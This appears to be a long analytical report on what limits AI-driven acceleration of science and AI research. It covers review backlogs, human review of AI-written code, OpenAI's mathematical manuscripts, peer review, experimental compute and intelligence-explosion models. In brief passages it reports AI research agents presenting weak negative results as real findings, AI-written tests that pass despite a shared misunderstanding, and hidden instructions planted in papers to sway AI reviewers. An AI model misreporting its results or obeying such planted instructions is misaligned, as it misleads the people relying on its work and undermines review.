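At 9.5 arrivals a day, the team still has 5 per cent of its time to spare, yet an item takes four times as long as it does at 8. Delays grow because several items sometimes arrive together, and the team can't save idle hours from quieter days for busier ones. If arrivals and reviews were perfectly regular, nothing would wait until arrivals passed 10 a day. AI agents that submit work in bursts could make the waits longer than the formula implies.

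When a review team is close to its limit, a little extra capacity shortens delays a lot. At 9.5 arrivals a day, reviewing 11 items a day instead of 10 cuts the time an item takes to get through review from two days to 16 hours. But if AI doubles arrivals to 19, the backlog of a team that reviews 10 a day grows by nine items a day until the team nearly doubles its capacity. People often respond by reading less carefully or skipping some reviews. Waiting times may then look normal while the checking gets worse.

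### Software

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

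| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company met its target, but pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved without comment about twice as many as before. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went through with no human review.

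Pull requests that still got a careful review took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still 73 hours in 2026. The average delay across the company fell mainly because more work skipped careful review.

The code did not get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but little evidence against slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. Reversals are also a weak test when fewer people read the code, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it.

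AI probably caused only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

Public code shows a similar fall in human review, though the cause is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790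 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. The paper's own data, from one company, show no extra rounds, but AI-written changes there took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

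| Stage | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Published releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. Because this is well below one, extra code adds little to final output unless people can also do more of the later work. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, an elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a θ of −3, which would lower his limit of 2.25 to about 1.7. The comparison is rough because software stages differ from research tasks.

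Some of the drop from stage to stage comes from how output is counted. AI tends to write longer code, so 17 times as many lines probably do much less than 17 times as much, and one release can contain any number of improvements. Data on how much people use new apps avoid this problem. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. If people need more time, their attention is another bottleneck, which faster code review would not remove.

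An earlier trial by METR found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. They spent part of the extra time checking and correcting what AI had written. METR ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

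METR began a second round in August 2025. Returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but neither result was statistically significant. Many developers also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so these figures probably understate the time saved. In February 2026, METR concluded that AI was likely to be speeding developers up by then. The slowdown in the first round is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but the type of project still matters. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer projects and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

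### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, some on problems that mathematicians had studied for decades.

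About 42 per cent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People have to check the rest. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts.

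Independent checking had made little further progress by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The errors found early are a poor guide to how many remain, because nobody has checked a random sample.

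People can take much longer to understand a result than AI takes to produce it. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had found. OpenAI then published a proof of the same conjecture in October. If each of the 372 groups took two people ten days, the whole collection would take one person over 30 years of working days. Many mathematicians could share the work, but only a few may be qualified to judge a specialised result.

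Poor writing makes this worse. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. But the quality varies. According to Infobae, another mathematician told Scientific American that the papers he looked at were better than usual at citing other people's work.

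AI developers can't reliably check AI's work themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems that experts had set as a test. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, but that experts found a mistake in one the company had been confident about.

### Journals and conferences

Journals and conferences already had too many submissions to review before AI could write papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025. Most reviewers are researchers who also submit papers, so as a field grows, it gains reviewers as well as papers. But when AI helps each researcher write more, the number of papers grows faster than the number of reviewers. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that after researchers seemed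 to have started using these models, they posted about a third more papers on one preprint site and over half more on two others.

Peer review was also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge some of the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite these experiments and warn that AI makes it easy to submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

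For this reason, Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter test. They gave AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

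They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half the money. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

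Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Newer models may also do better. The study was small partly because careful grading took experts days, so slow checking also limits what anyone can learn about AI's research ability.

### More papers and slower progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that a flood of papers could hold science back. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they cite, progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, scientists who compared Nobel Prize discoveries from different decades rated the recent ones about as important as the early ones, even though science had gained far more money and people. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

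The argument is that scientists can read only so many papers, so when more appear, they rely more on work that is already well known. New ideas are then less likely to be noticed, which gives researchers less reason to risk working on them. Universities add to the problem by rewarding the number of papers, which is easier to measure than progress.

Errors also last longer when nobody has time to find them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already counted more than 600 papers across 30 fields with errors in their use of machine learning. Peer reviewers rarely examine a study's code, and many researchers don't share it.

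They also think science needs people to understand its results. Their example is the mathematician William Thurston, who proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. His proofs were hard to follow and left few famous problems for others to solve, so students avoided the field, although he thought many interesting questions remained. OpenAI's results could have a similar effect on a larger scale. According to Bañuelos, the mathematician Terence Tao compared them to film spoilers, because people can't explore a problem as richly once they know a solution exists.

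One good reply is that progress may have slowed because the remaining problems are harder, which would make the extra papers a response to the slowdown and not its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because new fields keep supplying easier problems, but that does not rule it out. Another is that the measures of progress are weak, as they acknowledge. One measure, based on citations, does not count AlphaFold as a breakthrough.

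A commenter on the essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to were predicting much more capable systems. The mathematics of late 2026 gives this objection some support. If the proofs hold up, a model that solves problems people have failed to solve for decades is doing more than increasing the number of papers.

If people are building on the results, a correct proof that nobody understands is worth little until somebody explains it. If AI systems can read and extend one another's results, human attention limits progress less, but an error could spread a long way before anyone notices. Understanding also matters less in practical fields. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a weather forecast can be useful even if nobody understands how the model made it.

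There is strong evidence that paper counts are a bad measure of progress, but much weaker evidence that too many papers slow progress. Most of the weaker evidence predates language models.

### Remedies

Formal proofs, automated tests and AI reviewers can reduce how much people have to read, but each leaves them something else to check. Limits on submissions instead reduce how much work comes in.

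Formal proof saves the most reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten mathematical results, along with proofs in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of the 249 pages. AI can also write formal proofs quickly. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

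When software checks the work, people still have to check the specification. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. For instance, a theorem about numbers that are both positive and negative is easy to prove but worthless, because there are no such numbers. A similar mistake could be hard to spot in a long definition. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, software verifies the solutions automatically, but new problems need careful review.

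A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone who learned the argument from the paper would be learning one that the computer had not checked.

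Lean can't check whether a result is new either. Scientific American reports that the main step in one of the August results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so it was less original than it first appeared. The start-up Axiom pairs its formal proofs with versions written for people, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of them, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This seems better than publishing either version alone. But formal proof can't help much outside mathematics and some kinds of software. For example, it can't show that a drug works.

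Automated tests apply more widely. A programmer writes examples of what a program should do, and a computer runs them after every change. This catches many mistakes with little effort, and many scientists could benefit from adopting this practice. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the same AI system writes both the program and the tests, it can misunderstand the task in the same way twice, and every test will pass. So people have to review the tests, which is usually less work than reviewing the program.

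AI reviewers can handle any amount of text, but people still have to check their work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 80 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the good ones. People then read 135 changes instead of 1,000, and 10 faulty changes get through. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 10, they would have to read about 220 of the changes that passed. Even with this audit, they would read only about a third of the 1,000 changes. People need to do the audit themselves because a second AI reviewer might miss the same faults as the first.

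AI reviewers seem to have only partly reduced the work of checking so far. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers checked whether AI's comments on code were valid. Those who used AI for review still had difficulty with too many pull requests, though heavy workloads may be why they adopted it. Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that instructions aimed at AI reviewers have been found in published papers.

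Good reviews also help only if the author can act on them. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study asked for AI reviews dozens of times. The reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

Limiting submissions can reduce a backlog without adding a new checker. In the queue example, cutting arrivals from 12 to 9 a day stops the backlog from growing endlessly and brings the average delay down to one day. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health began limiting each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. A limit makes researchers choose their best work, which they can often judge with less effort than a reviewer can. But it also delays good work by unusually productive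 people, and a company could get around a limit per person by submitting under many names. An alternative is to require a formal proof or a set of tests before a person reviews the work, which shifts more of the effort to whoever produced it.

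## Can AI speed up AI research if computing power is scarce?

AI researchers usually can't work out by reasoning alone whether a new method will improve a model. They have to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare the two. These experiments don't require waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, but they do require experimental compute, meaning computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or run the finished model.

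A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold AI research back even if AI did all the thinking. Such a shortage would matter more here than in other fields because better AI can do more of the research that produces still better AI.

### How laboratories divide their computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had published accounts before selling shares (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

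| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. The shares are also rough. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

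Even so, these companies spent far more on finding out what works than on training the models they released. That suggests experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show whether better thinking could replace some of them.

OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was expected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. So far, laboratories have added researchers and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to progress.

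### Are researchers and computing power substitutes?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the two. In their model, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F(K, L)^m

- φ (phi) describes whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research.
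- *K* is research compute and *L* is the work of researchers, whether human or AI.
- *F* combines *K* and *L* with an elasticity of substitution σ (sigma).
- *m* is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate more of one another's work.

Suppose AI can do everything human researchers do, while the laboratory's hardware stays the same. Better algorithms let the laboratory run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + m is above 1, a condition that earlier studies had found possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed amount of compute limits *F* however many AI researchers there are, and explosive progress requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

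They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Laboratories that minimise costs should use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of this response gives σ. Their first version treats raw computing power as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing.

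The same history can support both answers. In a hypothetical laboratory, wages double over several years, the price of a calculation falls by 80%, and the staff grows fourfold. The largest training run and total research compute both grow 400-fold.

| | Raw computing power | Experiments as large as the biggest model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit relative to wages | One tenth | 40 times |
| Units per employee | 100 times | One quarter |
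| Implied elasticity | 2 | About 0.4 |

In the first column, compute per employee rises by much more than its price falls, so the laboratory seems to switch readily to the cheaper input. In the second, each experiment needs 400 times as many calculations at a fifth of the price, so it costs 80 times as much, while wages only double. The laboratory still runs as many experiments as before, and the number per employee falls only to a quarter of its earlier level, which suggests that the laboratory can't easily do without experiments.

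Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share was higher, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, but constant, the estimates would not be affected. But if the share changed, the number of large experiments changed too, and the second estimate could be badly wrong. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two inputs weak complements.

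Price may not explain much of what the laboratories did. They also bought more compute because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them.

### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Tom Davidson had already argued, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that compute would probably limit AI research less than economists' usual estimates imply. Those estimates come from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing. They correspond to values of about −1.2 to −0.15 for θ, the strength of bottlenecks in Jones's model.

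If compute and thinking have equal weight and compute stays fixed, unlimited thinking can speed up research by at most 2^(−1/θ).

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and thinks θ is probably between −0.2 and 0. This is because he and the AI researchers he spoke to think a laboratory with unlimited thinking could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose more informative ones and make all its code more efficient. For example, suppose AI makes the code twice as efficient, shrinks each experiment to a tenth of its size, and stops half the experiments after a tenth of their planned run. The same hardware could then run about 36 times as many experiments.

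Whitfill and Wu's model holds the supply of experiments fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms instead doubles both the supply of experiments and the number of researchers, *F* also doubles. Explosive progress then requires only that φ + m be above 1, even when σ is below 1.

One objection is that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and fixed hardware can run only a fixed number of these. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI computing, yet algorithms kept improving at about the same pace. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary, unless the algorithms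 looked better because the training runs grew.

He also points out that economists have usually studied cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and where firms added more workers, not smarter ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the typical one. Their median guess was six times. This is a reason to doubt the usual estimates, but a survey of eight people is weak evidence for a new one.

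Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of algorithmic gains worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden considered less extreme outcomes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

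Scarce compute could prevent an intelligence explosion even without setting a hard limit. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of laboratories' research spending. With that share, if θ is zero, doubling the amount of thinking while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts their estimates of the returns to AI research to a third of their original values and puts all of them below the level needed for an explosion. They stress that the data are poor, partly because they leave out university research that laboratories also use.

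### Gains that depend on scale

Davidson's case depends heavily on small experiments being a good guide to large models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed inventions one at a time from a small modern model and found that most had saved less than half of the computing. Together, all the inventions they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017.

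The researchers found most of the missing gain in two changes that help more as models grow. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, a modern transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest standard and 1/29 to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimate that the switch produced a 352-fold gain. The second change was a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text, which they estimate produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

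If this is right, algorithmic progress depended largely on growth in computing power and would slow if that growth stopped. This would also weaken Davidson's argument from the past decade, because the apparently steady improvement in algorithms could have come mainly from laboratories using them at ever larger scales.

Small experiments can be misleading. The earlier rule for dividing computing power, which a better one has since replaced, was wrong partly because researchers had worked it out on models that were too small. The transformer is a more encouraging case, because a small experiment would have shown that it outperformed the LSTM, though not by how much.

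The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the models Gundlach and colleagues trained. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so small errors in the trend would change the figure a lot. The researchers also did not test better training data or anything invented after 2023, including methods for training models to reason at length.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past gains favoured large models but suggest another reason why. Laboratories that expected more computing power each year had little reason to look for methods that worked best with a fixed amount. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for such methods and find them. This is similar to Rosenberg's view that a shortage attracts inventors' attention, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

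### When would progress keep accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips, and ask when it would happen. Even if AI could do all AI research, progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster than AI improved.

In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

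(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. Their product is the strength of the whole loop, so one low elasticity can stop it.

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the first term about 1. They estimate the third term from data on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points, which gives a value of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, because the effect of an algorithm may depend on scale.

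The second term is the least certain, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

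Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives

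4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's own impressions, which were wrong in METR's early-2025 trial. It also describes the work of staff, not research as a whole. If staff account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, a fourfold gain for staff becomes a 1.6-fold gain for research when θ is zero, or about 3 per cent per point. The survey also covered Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

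But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is also uncertain. This table shows what it would be under other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with their other figures unchanged.

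| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Initial training, the figure they use | 3 times | 15% |
| All training methods, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All training methods, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even a 9 per cent gain would be enough. But that estimate is from 2026, when research effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the gain needed again. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining, and much weaker evidence of how soon it might.

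*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two effects of AI progress: laboratories get more research from each unit of compute, and fewer tasks remain that only humans can do. But the model doesn't include a limit from experimental compute, so it can't show whether such a limit would stop AI research from accelerating.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", a burst of acceleration that soon fades. Suppose training requires two processes whose costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency *A* is given by

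1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

In this example, each process costs 50 units at the start and AI improves only the second.

| Improvement in the second process | Cost of the first | Cost of the second | Total cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82 |
| 100 times | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 |

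Amdahl's law applies here to cost instead of time. Once the second process has become ten times as efficient, doubling its efficiency makes training only 5 per cent more efficient overall. The feedback loop weakens at the same rate, because better AI keeps improving a process that hardly affects the total cost. Rapid progress can resume only if AI also improves the first process.

Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing power, such as making existing code run faster. It should help less with new model designs, which may need large experiments to test.

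In a METR study, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but gained little more after spending a few thousand dollars per run, whereas human work kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are a poor guide to research on larger models.

### Laboratories' own reports

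AI companies have reported much larger gains than these calculations imply for research as a whole. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But writing code is an early stage of the work, and Demirer and colleagues found that far more code led to only slightly more releases.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. The growth is good evidence that OpenAI finds these tools useful, but it measures the resources used for research rather than the resulting progress. If algorithms did not improve much faster during those months, the return to research effort may have fallen.

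Anthropic also compared its AI's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. This comparison is more relevant than a count of code, because Davidson expects AI to save compute partly by choosing better experiments. But it doesn't show how much compute the better decisions saved.

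On tests of AI research, the latest models generally optimised programs better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to do it, but they often failed at complex debugging. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were better at engineering than at testing their ideas. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

Together, the reports are strong evidence that AI does much more of the work in AI research than it did in 2024, but much weaker evidence that research has sped up by a similar amount. If computing power for experiments is the bottleneck, programmers could produce many times more code while algorithms improved only slightly faster.

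### Measurements that would settle the dispute

An experiment inside an AI lab would provide the most direct evidence on bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of research labour, using AI as a cheaper substitute for human labour. As a simpler alternative, they propose a survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

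Doubling the labour would not reveal much. This table assumes that the amount of compute is fixed and that compute starts with two thirds of the weight in research.

| Increase in research labour | Speed-up if θ is 0 | Speed-up if θ is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 10 times | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| 100 times | 4.64 | 1.49 |

An experiment could easily fail to distinguish 1.26 from 1.20, but it should be able to distinguish 4.64 from 1.49. Laboratories can't hire 100 times as many people for a test, but they could give one team 100 times as much AI labour as another. The result would still depend on how well the AI does the work.

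A laboratory could estimate the effect of better AI by randomly assigning some teams a new model and others the previous one. Most studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, which measures the total benefit of AI but not the benefit of one more point on the index.

Researchers outside the AI labs also lack basic data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend running AI for their own research, and little on how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital rather than labour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some measures of productivity and AI use, but neither has proposed a threshold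 at which it would limit automation.

Tests at several scales would show how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Gundlach and colleagues' results make such tests especially important, but only a few companies have enough computing power to run them on the largest models.

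## How fast can chips, electricity and factories be added?

AI companies can relieve a shortage of experimental compute by buying more chips, but the chips need a building, cooling and electricity. Data centres, which are warehouses filled with computers, provide these. The largest ones under construction need more than a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), of electricity. The Texas grid operator estimates that one megawatt supplies about 250 homes at peak demand (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026), so a gigawatt would supply about 250,000.

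Supply is growing quickly despite the bottlenecks. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of American data-centre capacity to come online in 2027, more than double the 2026 figure (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). Construction has begun on 22 GW of it, and most of the rest has financing.

### The links behind one data centre

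A chip factory, or "fab", prints processors on discs of silicon over about three months. Another plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. At the data centre site, the developer needs transformers to change the supply voltage, and either a grid connection or its own generators, usually gas turbines. It also needs land and local government approval.

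The table gives rough times for each link. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, found an average wait of 128 weeks for large transformers in 2025. By the end of that year, GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, had orders stretching into 2029. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the local utility warned developers in 2024 that a grid connection could take up to seven years.

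| Link | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Processors from an existing fab, including packaging | 4–6 months, plus any queue |
| New fab | 2 years in Taiwan, 3 or more in the US |
| Data-centre building | 1–2 years |
| Large transformer | 2.5 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3 years or more |
| Grid connection | 1–7 years |

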